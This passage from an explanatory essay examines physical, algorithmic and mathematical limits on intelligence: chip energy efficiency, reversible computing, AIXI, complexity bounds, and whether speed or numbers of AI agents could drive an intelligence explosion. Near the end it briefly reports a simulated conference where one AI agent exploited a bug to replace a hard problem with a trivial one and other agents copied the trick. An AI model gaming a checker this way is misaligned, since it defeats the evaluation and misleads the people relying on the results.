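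Nobody could build anything close to this. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles and does no computing. Releasing it would turn the laptop into a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine would also have to get rid of erroneous bits as heat. Even with one error per ten billion operations, about 4 × 10^26 watts would have to pass through it, roughly the Sun's power output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the maximum speed by a further three orders of magnitude for parallel computing and nine for serial computing.

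Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit in each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations a second. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Unless a machine can avoid almost all erasure, heat will limit it long before the Margolus–Levitin bound does.

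### How much energy does a current chip use?

According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which went into full production in 2026, can perform 7 × 10^20 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Dividing the power by that rate gives 1.4 × 10^-13 joules per operation, about 50 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

But each operation erases more than one bit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) reasons that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 10 bits per operation, the data centre uses about 5 million times the minimum energy.

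Ordinary circuits don't come close to the ideal of ten bits. By one estimate, even a very efficient processor would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If an 8-bit operation needs four times as many, and each switch discards one bit, the data centre uses between 4,000 and 400,000 times the minimum energy for that circuit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns that comparisons between arithmetic operations and bit erasures are only qualitative.

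| | Joules | Multiple of Landauer's minimum for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Ideal 8-bit operation that erases 10 bits | 2.9 × 10^-20 | 10 |
| Estimated limit for conventional chips, per 8-bit operation | 8.5 × 10^-16 | 300,000 |
| Human brain, at 20 watts and 10^15 operations a second | 2 × 10^-14 | 7 million |
| Rubin data centre, per 8-bit operation | 1.4 × 10^-13 | 50 million |

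The figure for the brain uses Carlsmith's central estimate, which could be 100 times too high or too low, so it isn't clear whether brains or chips are now more efficient. Both are very far from Landauer's limit.

### When will conventional chips stop improving?

The estimated limit for conventional chips comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the technology behind almost all current processors. They added up two energy costs for each operation:

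energy = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

The first term is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches. The second is the energy used to charge the wires between them, where C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L its average length and V the voltage. N appears in both terms because each transistor switch charges at least one wire.

Thermal noise keeps Q well above Landauer's minimum. If the energy that separates a 0 from a 1 is too small, the noise will flip the bit, and reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum. Ho and colleagues put Q between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. If we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per 4-bit operation and the wires use slightly more. Shrinking transistors does little to reduce the capacitance of each metre of wire, which has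 barely changed since 2007.

Ho and colleagues simulated many combinations of values and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule for the limit, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in either direction. Assuming that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, they calculated that this is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. On the same assumption, the limit is about 170 to 340 times the efficiency of the Rubin data centre, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. This range accounts for all the electricity the site uses, so the chips themselves are somewhat closer to the limit.

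Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that energy efficiency has recently improved by about 40% a year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement on the H100 would take about 16 years. Epoch AI's summary of the research puts the remaining improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold, which would take 12 to 21 years. Conventional chips would therefore reach their limit between the mid-2030s and the mid-2040s, if progress didn't slow as they approached it.

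Efficiency gains may well slow. Frank and Edwards (2025) report in *Industry perspective* that the semiconductor industry's roadmaps project only about a twofold improvement in the efficiency of individual logic gates over the next dozen years. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories in 2023 put conventional CMOS only about ten times below its ultimate low-level limit. These estimates cover only the basic switching circuitry, whereas Ho and colleagues also allow for designs that need fewer switches per operation. An H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs, so some of the 200-fold improvement could come from simpler, more specialised chips.

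However, the limit set by Ho and colleagues leaves out the energy needed to access external memory, which they estimate at about 5 × 10^-12 joules per bit, more than thirty times the energy of a 16-bit operation. Memory also limits speed. A Rubin chip has to perform about 1,800 operations at 4-bit precision on every byte it fetches to avoid idle arithmetic circuits. A language model writing one token for one user performs only about four operations per byte, so the chip has to serve more than 400 users at once to keep its circuits busy.

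Computing could also become much cheaper through lower chip prices alone, without any gain in efficiency. When Ho and colleagues did their analysis, an H100 cost about $30,000, while the electricity to run it for five years cost only about $3,000. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, keeps the efficiency limit from 2023 and assumes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper. It sets the maximum computing per dollar at 100,000 times the H100's. However, that limit is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the starting figure matches the H100's 16-bit speed. At equal precision the gap is nearer 6,000-fold, and *GATE* warns that other bottlenecks may come first.

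Conventional chips could still support far larger training runs. Ho and colleagues calculate that conventional chips at their limit, using as much energy as the world did in 2021, could perform about 10^35 FLOP in a year. That is several billion times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

### Could a different kind of chip go further?

Ho and colleagues considered only digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose their switching energy as heat. Their limit doesn't apply to optical or analogue computers, or to chips that compute inside their memory and so avoid much of the wiring.

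Reversible computing is the most direct way past Landauer's limit. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a computer that avoids deleting data by running its programs backwards. It calculates an answer, copies it out, and then reverses each step to return its working memory to the starting state. To save much energy, it must also raise and lower its voltages gradually, a technique called adiabatic switching, so that it can recover the charge and reuse it.

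Vaire Computing tested a chip of this kind, Ice River, in 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Ordinary progress saves roughly that much in a year. Outside engineers were impressed but thought the technology was a long way from mainstream use. Frank, who makes the case for reversible chips in *Industry perspective*, works at Vaire, so he has a commercial interest in conventional chips reaching their limits.

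The main drawback is speed. According to *RENESIS* (2026), adiabatic chips trade speed for energy roughly one for one. If a company cut the energy per operation tenfold, each chip would be about ten times slower, so it would need ten times as many chips to do the same work. Reversible circuits also need extra wires and extra steps to undo their calculations. If they erase a bit, they lose its full switching energy, which is far more than Landauer's minimum. Reversible computing would be more useful if chips were plentiful and electricity was scarce. At present AI companies are short of memory and advanced chips, so it is unlikely to contribute much to a takeoff that begins in the next few years.

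Forethought estimates that chip efficiency could improve by about two orders of magnitude with current technology and about six before reaching Landauer's limit, with more possible if reversible computing works. It also estimates that the number of chips could grow by another five orders of magnitude, because AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Capturing all the Sun's energy would add nine more orders of magnitude.

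### How much better could algorithms become?

Forethought estimates that software could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude, twice as many as it estimates for chips. The estimate starts from how efficiently people learn. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP while growing up. If developers used 10^29 FLOP to train an AI system whose operations were each as useful as one of the brain's, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person's. Software could then improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

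The brain isn't the best possible learner, so Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. Davidson and Houlden's longer paper, which Forethought published later in 2025, assumes a training run of 10^28 FLOP for AI that can do all AI research. That gives 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for catching up with the brain, so the total in their simulations is 6 to 16.

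The second part of the estimate multiplies seven guesses:

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More experience for a brain of the same size | 10–100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 times |
| Combining the best traits of different people | 3–10 times |
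| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3–30 times |
| Better communication than language allows | 3–10 times |

Together, the seven gains give a range from about 7,000 to nearly 10^14. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10^10, partly because some of the gains may overlap.

The first guess has the widest range. A common rule for language models is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. A brain has around 10^14 synapses, but if it takes in one piece of information a second for thirty years, it receives only about 10^9 pieces. By that rule, this is about two million times too few. A smaller network with more experience might therefore learn the same things with far less computing. But the rule comes from models trained on text, and Davidson and Houlden accept that the best balance between size and experience could be completely different for a brain.

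The comparison with the brain is also uncertain, because estimates of the brain's computing vary by orders of magnitude and counting only one lifetime leaves out what evolution had already built into it. The headroom also depends on how inefficient AI still is when it reaches human level. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could be trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, that AI would already learn more efficiently than a person, and the first part of the headroom would disappear.

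Past progress gives little support for such large numbers. Even the estimated 22,000-fold gain in language models between 2012 and 2023, much of which depended on larger training runs, is only a little over four orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden's range starts at a millionfold improvement on fixed hardware, or six orders of magnitude, and its top is ten billion times its bottom. They call the uncertainty massive. The figure of twelve orders of magnitude is best read as a reason to think that algorithms could improve a great deal, since it does not measure how much.

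Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. Developers may not be able to cut the compute for today's models by the same factor, because a task may need some minimum amount of computing that no algorithm can avoid.

A distant limit can still slow progress early. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that r falls steadily to zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1, and progress stops accelerating, after a sixth of the distance in orders of magnitude. That is about a tenfold gain if the limit is six orders of magnitude away, and about a 460-fold gain if it is sixteen away. Ord's growth curve hardly slows until the last factor of ten. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so how progress slows could matter as much as how far away the limit is.

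### Why are brains more limited than machines?

Human brains have much less room to improve. Douglas Fox explained why in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), drawing on work by the Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and others.

Neurons send signals by opening and closing ion channels, tiny valves made of protein. Heat alone can open a channel by accident. A stiffer channel would be more reliable but take more energy to open, so neurons use loose channels in large numbers, and the accidental openings mostly average out. A thinner axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, has room for fewer channels. Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones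 would produce more than 100.

Neurons therefore can't shrink much, and making the brain larger creates other problems. Signals have further to travel. Thicker axons carry them faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up signals by only about 40%. The brain is only 2% of the body's weight but already uses 20% of its energy at rest. Primates partly avoided the problem because their neurons stayed small as their brains grew. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit, but expects each further improvement to take more resources and achieve less.

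Chips face the same conflict between noise and energy, so their transistors need far more energy than Landauer's minimum. But a data centre can be much larger than a brain and use far more than 20 watts. Its signals travel through optical fibre at about two thirds of the speed of light, while the fastest nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second. Engineers can also replace a component that has reached its limit, whereas evolution has to modify the parts an animal already has. For example, in the early 2000s the chip industry expected current leaking through idle transistors to become the largest drain on power by the end of the decade. In the 2010s manufacturers adopted the FinFET, a transistor with a different shape, which cut the leakage by orders of magnitude.

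## Is there a most intelligent possible agent?

Physical limits apply to machines that someone could build. Mathematicians can also ask whether a best possible agent would exist if computing power were unlimited, and the answer depends on how they score agents.

### Scoring an agent in every environment

One possible score is Legg and Hutter's average over all computable tasks, which they set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so an environment that pays for winning at chess is a test of chess. The agent's universal intelligence is

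Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E,

where

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses an action for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions;
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ;
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ; and
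- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.

The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After seeing 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, but a more complicated formula from Legg and Hutter also fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

Suppose only three environments exist. The first two each have two buttons, A and B, and last for two rounds. In the first, each press of A gives a reward of 0.5, and in the second, each press of B does. The third is a chess match that gives a reward of 1 for a win. Suppose their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 10 bits long, respectively, though real chess would need far more.

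| Agent | A pays (weight 1/4) | B pays (weight 1/8) | Chess (weight 1/1,024) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Always presses A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Tries B, switches if it doesn't pay | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Tries A, switches if it doesn't pay | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Best possible agent | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3135 |

An agent can't tell the two button environments apart until it presses a button, so no agent can collect the full reward in both. It does best to press A first, because the environment that rewards A has more weight. The chess program scores almost nothing, and Legg and Hutter say the same of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could only play chess.

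### Why is there a top score, and why can't anyone compute it?

No agent can score above 1, because no environment pays more than 1 and all the weights together add up to at most 1. That much of the bound comes from the choice of scale. It is more informative that one agent attains the highest possible score. Hutter named this agent AIXI, and it does with all computable environments what the best agent in the table does with three:

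1. It rules out or marks down environments that fit poorly with its history so far.
2. It weights the rest by simplicity.
3. It works through every possible course of future actions and responses.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

An agent's score is its expected reward under these same weights, so choosing actions in this way maximises the score.

No computer can carry out the second step in full. To find the shortest program for an environment, it would have to try all the shorter ones, and some of them would run forever without producing an answer. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always determine which programs will stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

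For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the measure into a practical test that estimates the score.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that even an endless series of improving guesses can't reproduce AIXI's choices. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and no finite calculation can always confirm a tie. Leike and Hutter avoided this problem by constructing an agent that accepts any action close enough to the best. A computer can approximate this agent, but nobody could know how long to wait before trusting the computer's answer.

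### What would a limited version cost?

Hutter describes a computable version, AIXItl, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXItl considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per turn. Before its first turn, it searches through all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps every program that provably never overestimates the reward it will earn. On each turn, it runs these programs, each of which outputs an action and an estimate of the resulting reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

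AIXItl chooses its actions using programs within set limits on length and computing time per step. Each program estimates its own future reward and must have a proof that it never overestimates it. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good, judged by these estimates, as any such program. If one of these programs could outperform people and its estimates reflected this, AIXItl would outperform people too.

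Each turn takes about 2^l × t steps, because there are up to 2^l programs to run. If l is 200 bits, which is only 25 characters of text, there could be 1.6 × 10^60 programs. Even if each took a single step, Lloyd's imaginary laptop, running at the physical limit, would need more than 90 years to choose one action. The proof search beforehand would normally take far longer.

The guarantee also doesn't cover programs that perform very well but have no short proof that their estimates are sound, because AIXItl ignores them. Programs must also be able to take over plans that other programs started, and Hutter notes that it is hard to continue another player's game of chess.

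### Does the ranking depend on the programming language?

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the language or, formally, on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Any program can run on a different machine with a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to K. Legg and Hutter expected this difference to be small for reasonable machines.

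But the weight halves with every bit, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight about a millionfold. In the example above, suppose another machine needs only 1 bit for chess, and 5 and 6 bits for the two button environments. The chess program now scores 0.5, and the agent that tries A first scores 0.04.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of machine can make AIXI keep to any computable behaviour, such as doing nothing. They design a machine on which a very short program describes a world where everything is normal while the agent keeps to that behaviour, but if it ever does anything else, it receives no reward again. An AIXI based on this machine gives that world so much weight that it never departs from the behaviour, unless it expects almost no reward from continuing. It therefore never learns that it could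 safely do anything else. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, it could get only a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing.

This AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine's scale. There are also machines on whose scale doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behaviour possible. Requiring short translators wouldn't exclude such machines. If "almost no reward" means 1% of the maximum, Leike and Hutter's bound implies that the bad machine needs only about seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

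*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a choice of weights that stops AIXItl from acting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to set the weights.

For any one reference machine, there is still a top score and an agent that attains it. Leike and Hutter also proved that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to that score. A long enough table of AIXI's actions would do, although nobody could compile it without AIXI. Since no computable agent reaches the top score, there is always a slightly better computable agent, and improvement could in principle continue forever, with gains that shrink towards zero.

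A weaker kind of optimality doesn't depend on the machine. If an agent explores more than AIXI does, its average performance in every computable environment can approach the best achievable from the situations it gets into. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends more exploration to remedy bad weights. But the agent may have to take actions that it expects to lose it a great deal of reward. It could also meet this standard after falling into a trap where even the best possible action earns very little. The theory doesn't identify a single most intelligent agent, because which agent is best depends on how much weight each environment gets.

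### The best program for a fixed amount of compute

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a simpler argument in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed in *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*. There are only finitely many ways to use 10^40 operations, so for any particular notion of "best", at least one of them must be the best. Someone still has to decide what counts as best, but the argument doesn't require AIXI or a list of all possible environments.

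So a software explosion on fixed hardware must eventually end. The argument doesn't establish how good the best program is or how to find it. There are about 10^301 different programs of 1,000 bits, far too many to test one by one. More hardware can raise the limit but not lower it, since a larger computer can run everything a smaller one can.

Christiano thinks that even with unlimited compute, some behaviour would be optimal for a given goal. Working out that behaviour would almost certainly involve simulating every universe the agent might be in, so no physical machine could do it.

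### Must a powerful predictor be complicated?

Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program can learn to predict everything, even with unlimited computing and data. AI systems that keep improving their own software therefore can't arrive at such a program.

In his model, a predictor reads a sequence of bits and guesses the next one. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what it guesses. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess.

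A 500-bit predictor fails on some sequence whose shortest program is also about 500 bits long. To learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits, a predictor must be at least about n bits long. Legg showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can do this.

Legg also proved that beyond a certain complexity, no mathematical proof can show that a particular predictor is this powerful. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs and output the first predictor proved powerful enough. The search program would then be a short description of a predictor that can't have one. He estimates this limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of logic and reference machine.

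He concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The same applies to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. This gives some support to the view that AI research needs experiments, and therefore chips. But the theorem only rules out proofs of a very strong property. Researchers could still prove that a new design is better in a narrower respect, or predict correctly that it will probably work.

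The required complexity is not much of an obstacle in practice. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, while a model with 100 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 800 billion bits. The sequences that defeat simple predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg describes a simple predictor that eventually learns any sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce. That includes everything computers can generate reasonably quickly, but the predictor's own running time grows exponentially, so it would need far too much computing to be useful.

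### What would a bound do to an explosion?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter notes that an upper bound on intelligence seems, at first sight, to rule out an intelligence explosion. He then considers a world that consists only of chess. Perfect play exists, because a player could in principle follow every line to the end of the game, but no practical computer could do this. Programs could keep getting closer to perfect play without ever reaching it.

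Let I be a program's intelligence, where 1 is perfect play. The same progress measured as 1/(1 − I) has no maximum, like the number of tasks between errors in Ord's example. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a gain of 0.001 always means a slightly better player. Similarly, Walsh notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. A growth curve therefore can't show whether intelligence is exploding without an account of what the systems can do at each point.

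Tiny differences on a bounded scale could also have large effects. Hutter suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a very small advantage might decide which ones survive. The weights make this more plausible. If the shortest program for our world were 1,000 bits long, the world's weight would be about 10^-301, so going from helpless to perfect in our world alone would hardly change an agent's universal intelligence. An upper bound on this measure is therefore little evidence of a limit on practical power.

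Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum but couldn't rule it out. He also thinks an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources is implausible, even with better algorithms. Christiano's argument supports him in that growth on fixed hardware must stop somewhere, but it doesn't show that growth would stop early. Hutter doesn't estimate how much growth is possible. If Davidson and Houlden's guess of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is even roughly right, there is room for a very large increase before growth stops.

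The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used computability theory in 2012 to argue against superintelligence. He modelled a developing mind as an endless series of finite machines, each passing some of its information to the next. The series doesn't have to follow a rule that a computer could calculate, so as a whole it can solve problems that no single program can. He found infinitely many levels of such systems, with no highest one.

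Wiedermann argued that human-level intelligence lies no higher than Σ2, the second level in a standard ranking of problems that computers can't solve in general. One problem at this level is deciding whether a given program has any input that makes it run forever. The difficulty of some of these problems grows faster than any computable function. He concluded that even exponential growth in computing power wouldn't solve them or lead to superintelligence.

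The argument is weak against the kind of machine Good described. In Wiedermann's model, only the infinite series as a whole has the extra power. At any given moment the mind is one finite machine, which an ordinary computer could simulate. His conclusion also depends on measuring intelligence by the ability to solve uncomputable problems, but a machine could make scientific discoveries a thousand times faster than all of humanity without solving any uncomputable problem.

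### Which problems stay hard for any intelligence?

Turing proved that no computable method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit applies to every computer, though a better programmer, human or AI, can work out the answer for more programs.

Other problems have a method that always works but takes too long. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists computational complexity among Walsh's reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard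 problem has a polynomial-time method.

If each additional item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. But the work doesn't have to grow this quickly for every NP-hard problem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most experts had relied on, held that one standard NP-hard problem, finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, takes exponential time in the worst case. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the hypothesis false. The difference could be large. A problem with 100 unknowns takes about 10^30 steps if the work grows as 2^n, but only about 1,000 if it grows as 2^√n.

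An intelligent system often doesn't need a perfect answer, but approximate answers have limits too. Suppose the task is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A random division puts half the links between the groups on average. A method based on semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation technique, guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee 88% for every network unless P equals NP. The conjecture is about puzzles in which a player colours points. Each rule links two points, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because the player can try each colour for one point and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard if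 even a few rules conflict, and that with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from those in which no more than 1% can.

OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is now known to be NP-hard.

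Other problems have similar limits. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026) describes a proof by the mathematician Dor Minzer and two doctoral students about colouring networks so that no two linked points match. Even when three colours are enough, finding a valid colouring with any fixed larger number of colours, such as a thousand, is NP-hard. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that it is also hard to approximate the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target.

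These limits matter in practice only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. They also concern worst cases, so a method that fails on some specially constructed network may still do very well on the networks engineers actually use. A more intelligent system could also find more of the patterns that make particular cases easy.

These limits also don't imply that the maximum possible intelligence is near human level. There is no good evidence that brains can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, so people face the same limits as machines. A computer can divide a network of a million points into two groups with a guarantee that the number of links between them is at least 87.8% of the maximum, while a person working by hand couldn't even examine all the links.

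## Do speed, numbers and quality of thought each have a limit?

A computer that divides a network of a million points follows steps that a person could follow too, only far more slowly. Machines might also have advantages other than speed. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a system could surpass people, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises:

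- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't manage in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at ordinary ones.

Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence (speed, numbers or quality of thought) could eventually produce the other two. A fast mind, for example, could design a better one. He therefore thought all three had the same "indirect reach", though they differ in "direct reach", or what each can do by itself. A limit on one form would stop a takeoff only if it also kept that form from producing the others.

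### How much would faster thinking help?

An hour would seem like six weeks to a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, and a 90-day training run would seem like 246 years. Operators could pause an AI system so that it didn't experience the wait, but the training run would still take 90 days.

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, shows how much this matters. If a share f of a project can't go any faster and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole project goes

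1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast. Suppose that 10% of a project consists of waiting for machines, deliveries or other people. Thinking ten times as fast makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and thinking a thousand times as fast makes it 9.9 times as fast. No speed of thought can make it more than ten times as fast, because the waiting remains.

The share of time spent waiting differs greatly between fields, and in mathematics it is close to zero. Genewein and colleagues point out that researchers can't simulate the weather, living organisms or whole societies precisely enough to replace every real experiment, and that real experiments run in real time. If a medical trial spends four of its five years following patients, unlimited thinking speed would make it only 1.25 times as fast.

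AI research falls in between. A TasteVal task allows 120 hours. If someone used all of them, including 40 hours of computing, and did no thinking while the experiments ran, faster thinking could make the attempt at most three times as fast.

Yudkowsky was more optimistic in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), guessing that researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might speed up AI progress about 50 times. By Amdahl's law, this implies that only about 2% of research time is waiting that can't be shortened. The law treats the amount of waiting as fixed, but Yudkowsky expected the researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. He gave no data for his guess, which depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

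### What do extra minds add?

Running a thousand copies of an AI system is easier than making one copy think a thousand times as fast. But extra copies can shorten only the work they can divide among themselves. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days: 10 days of waiting, 30 days of thinking in which each step depends on the last, and 60 days of thinking that a team could divide perfectly.

| | Waiting | Sequential thinking | Divisible thinking | Total |
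|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 days | 30 days | 60 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 people | 10 days | 30 days | 0.06 days | 40.1 days |
| One mind 1,000 times as fast | 10 days | 0.03 days | 0.06 days | 10.1 days |

*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast enough single mind could generally do at least as well as a comparable group. A group might do better by combining different knowledge and approaches, though a single mind could also try several approaches in turn.

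Teams also lose time on work they can divide, partly because members duplicate each other's effort, which Ord includes in the "stepping-on-toes effect". Suppose there are 1,000 ideas worth testing and each AI agent picks one at random. A thousand agents would test about 632 different ideas, and ten thousand would test nearly all of them, which is only about 1.6 times as many.

A shared list of ideas would prevent this duplication, but the agents would have to keep it up to date. Coordination also gets harder as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while 10,000 people form almost 50 million. Human organisations cope by adding layers of management. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups might need fewer layers, because a central AI system could exchange information directly with every member.

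A chess match illustrates how badly people can combine their efforts. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. MIRI's reply to Chollet attributes his win partly to the slowness of human speech. One game is little evidence, though, and choosing a chess move is harder to divide among people than most large projects.

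One commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* reported using four lists of significant advances to estimate scientists' productivity. Advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The commenter concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, mainly because the scientific community can't absorb what they produce.

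Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, blamed the lack of easy discoveries. Many laboratories could do the first graphene experiments, which were simple, but later ones required stacking several materials almost perfectly. We can't tell from the lists which explanation is right. The lists may also understate recent progress, because the people who compile them tend to include only the most famous advances of each period.

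### What have large teams of AI agents achieved?

AI companies can now directly test how much using many agents helps. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The computer-checked proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

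That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. If half the work was duplicated, one agent could have done the rest in about 50 years. Running so many agents therefore saved decades, and no essential chain of steps can have taken more than 88 hours.

Also in September, Anthropic used a much smaller team to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company reported that dozens of agents, working under one researcher, wrote the proof in 11 days. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents could work from an existing argument and divide it into parts.

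These successes may not carry over to every kind of research. A proof checker can test each part of a proof automatically, which makes it easier to combine the work of many agents. Most scientific claims have no equivalent test. Even in mathematics, the checker has to be sound, because a larger group can spread mistakes as well as discoveries. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which one agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some objected and tried to alert the organisers.

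It is also unclear how much the number of agents contributed to the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite with no outside force. Good direction from a few people may have mattered as much as the number of agents.

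### Can people already understand everything?

Adding more copies of the same mind may not produce an idea that a better mind would have. Ord notes that some models of an intelligence explosion are really models of a "labour explosion", because they include growth in the amount of AI labour but not in intelligence.

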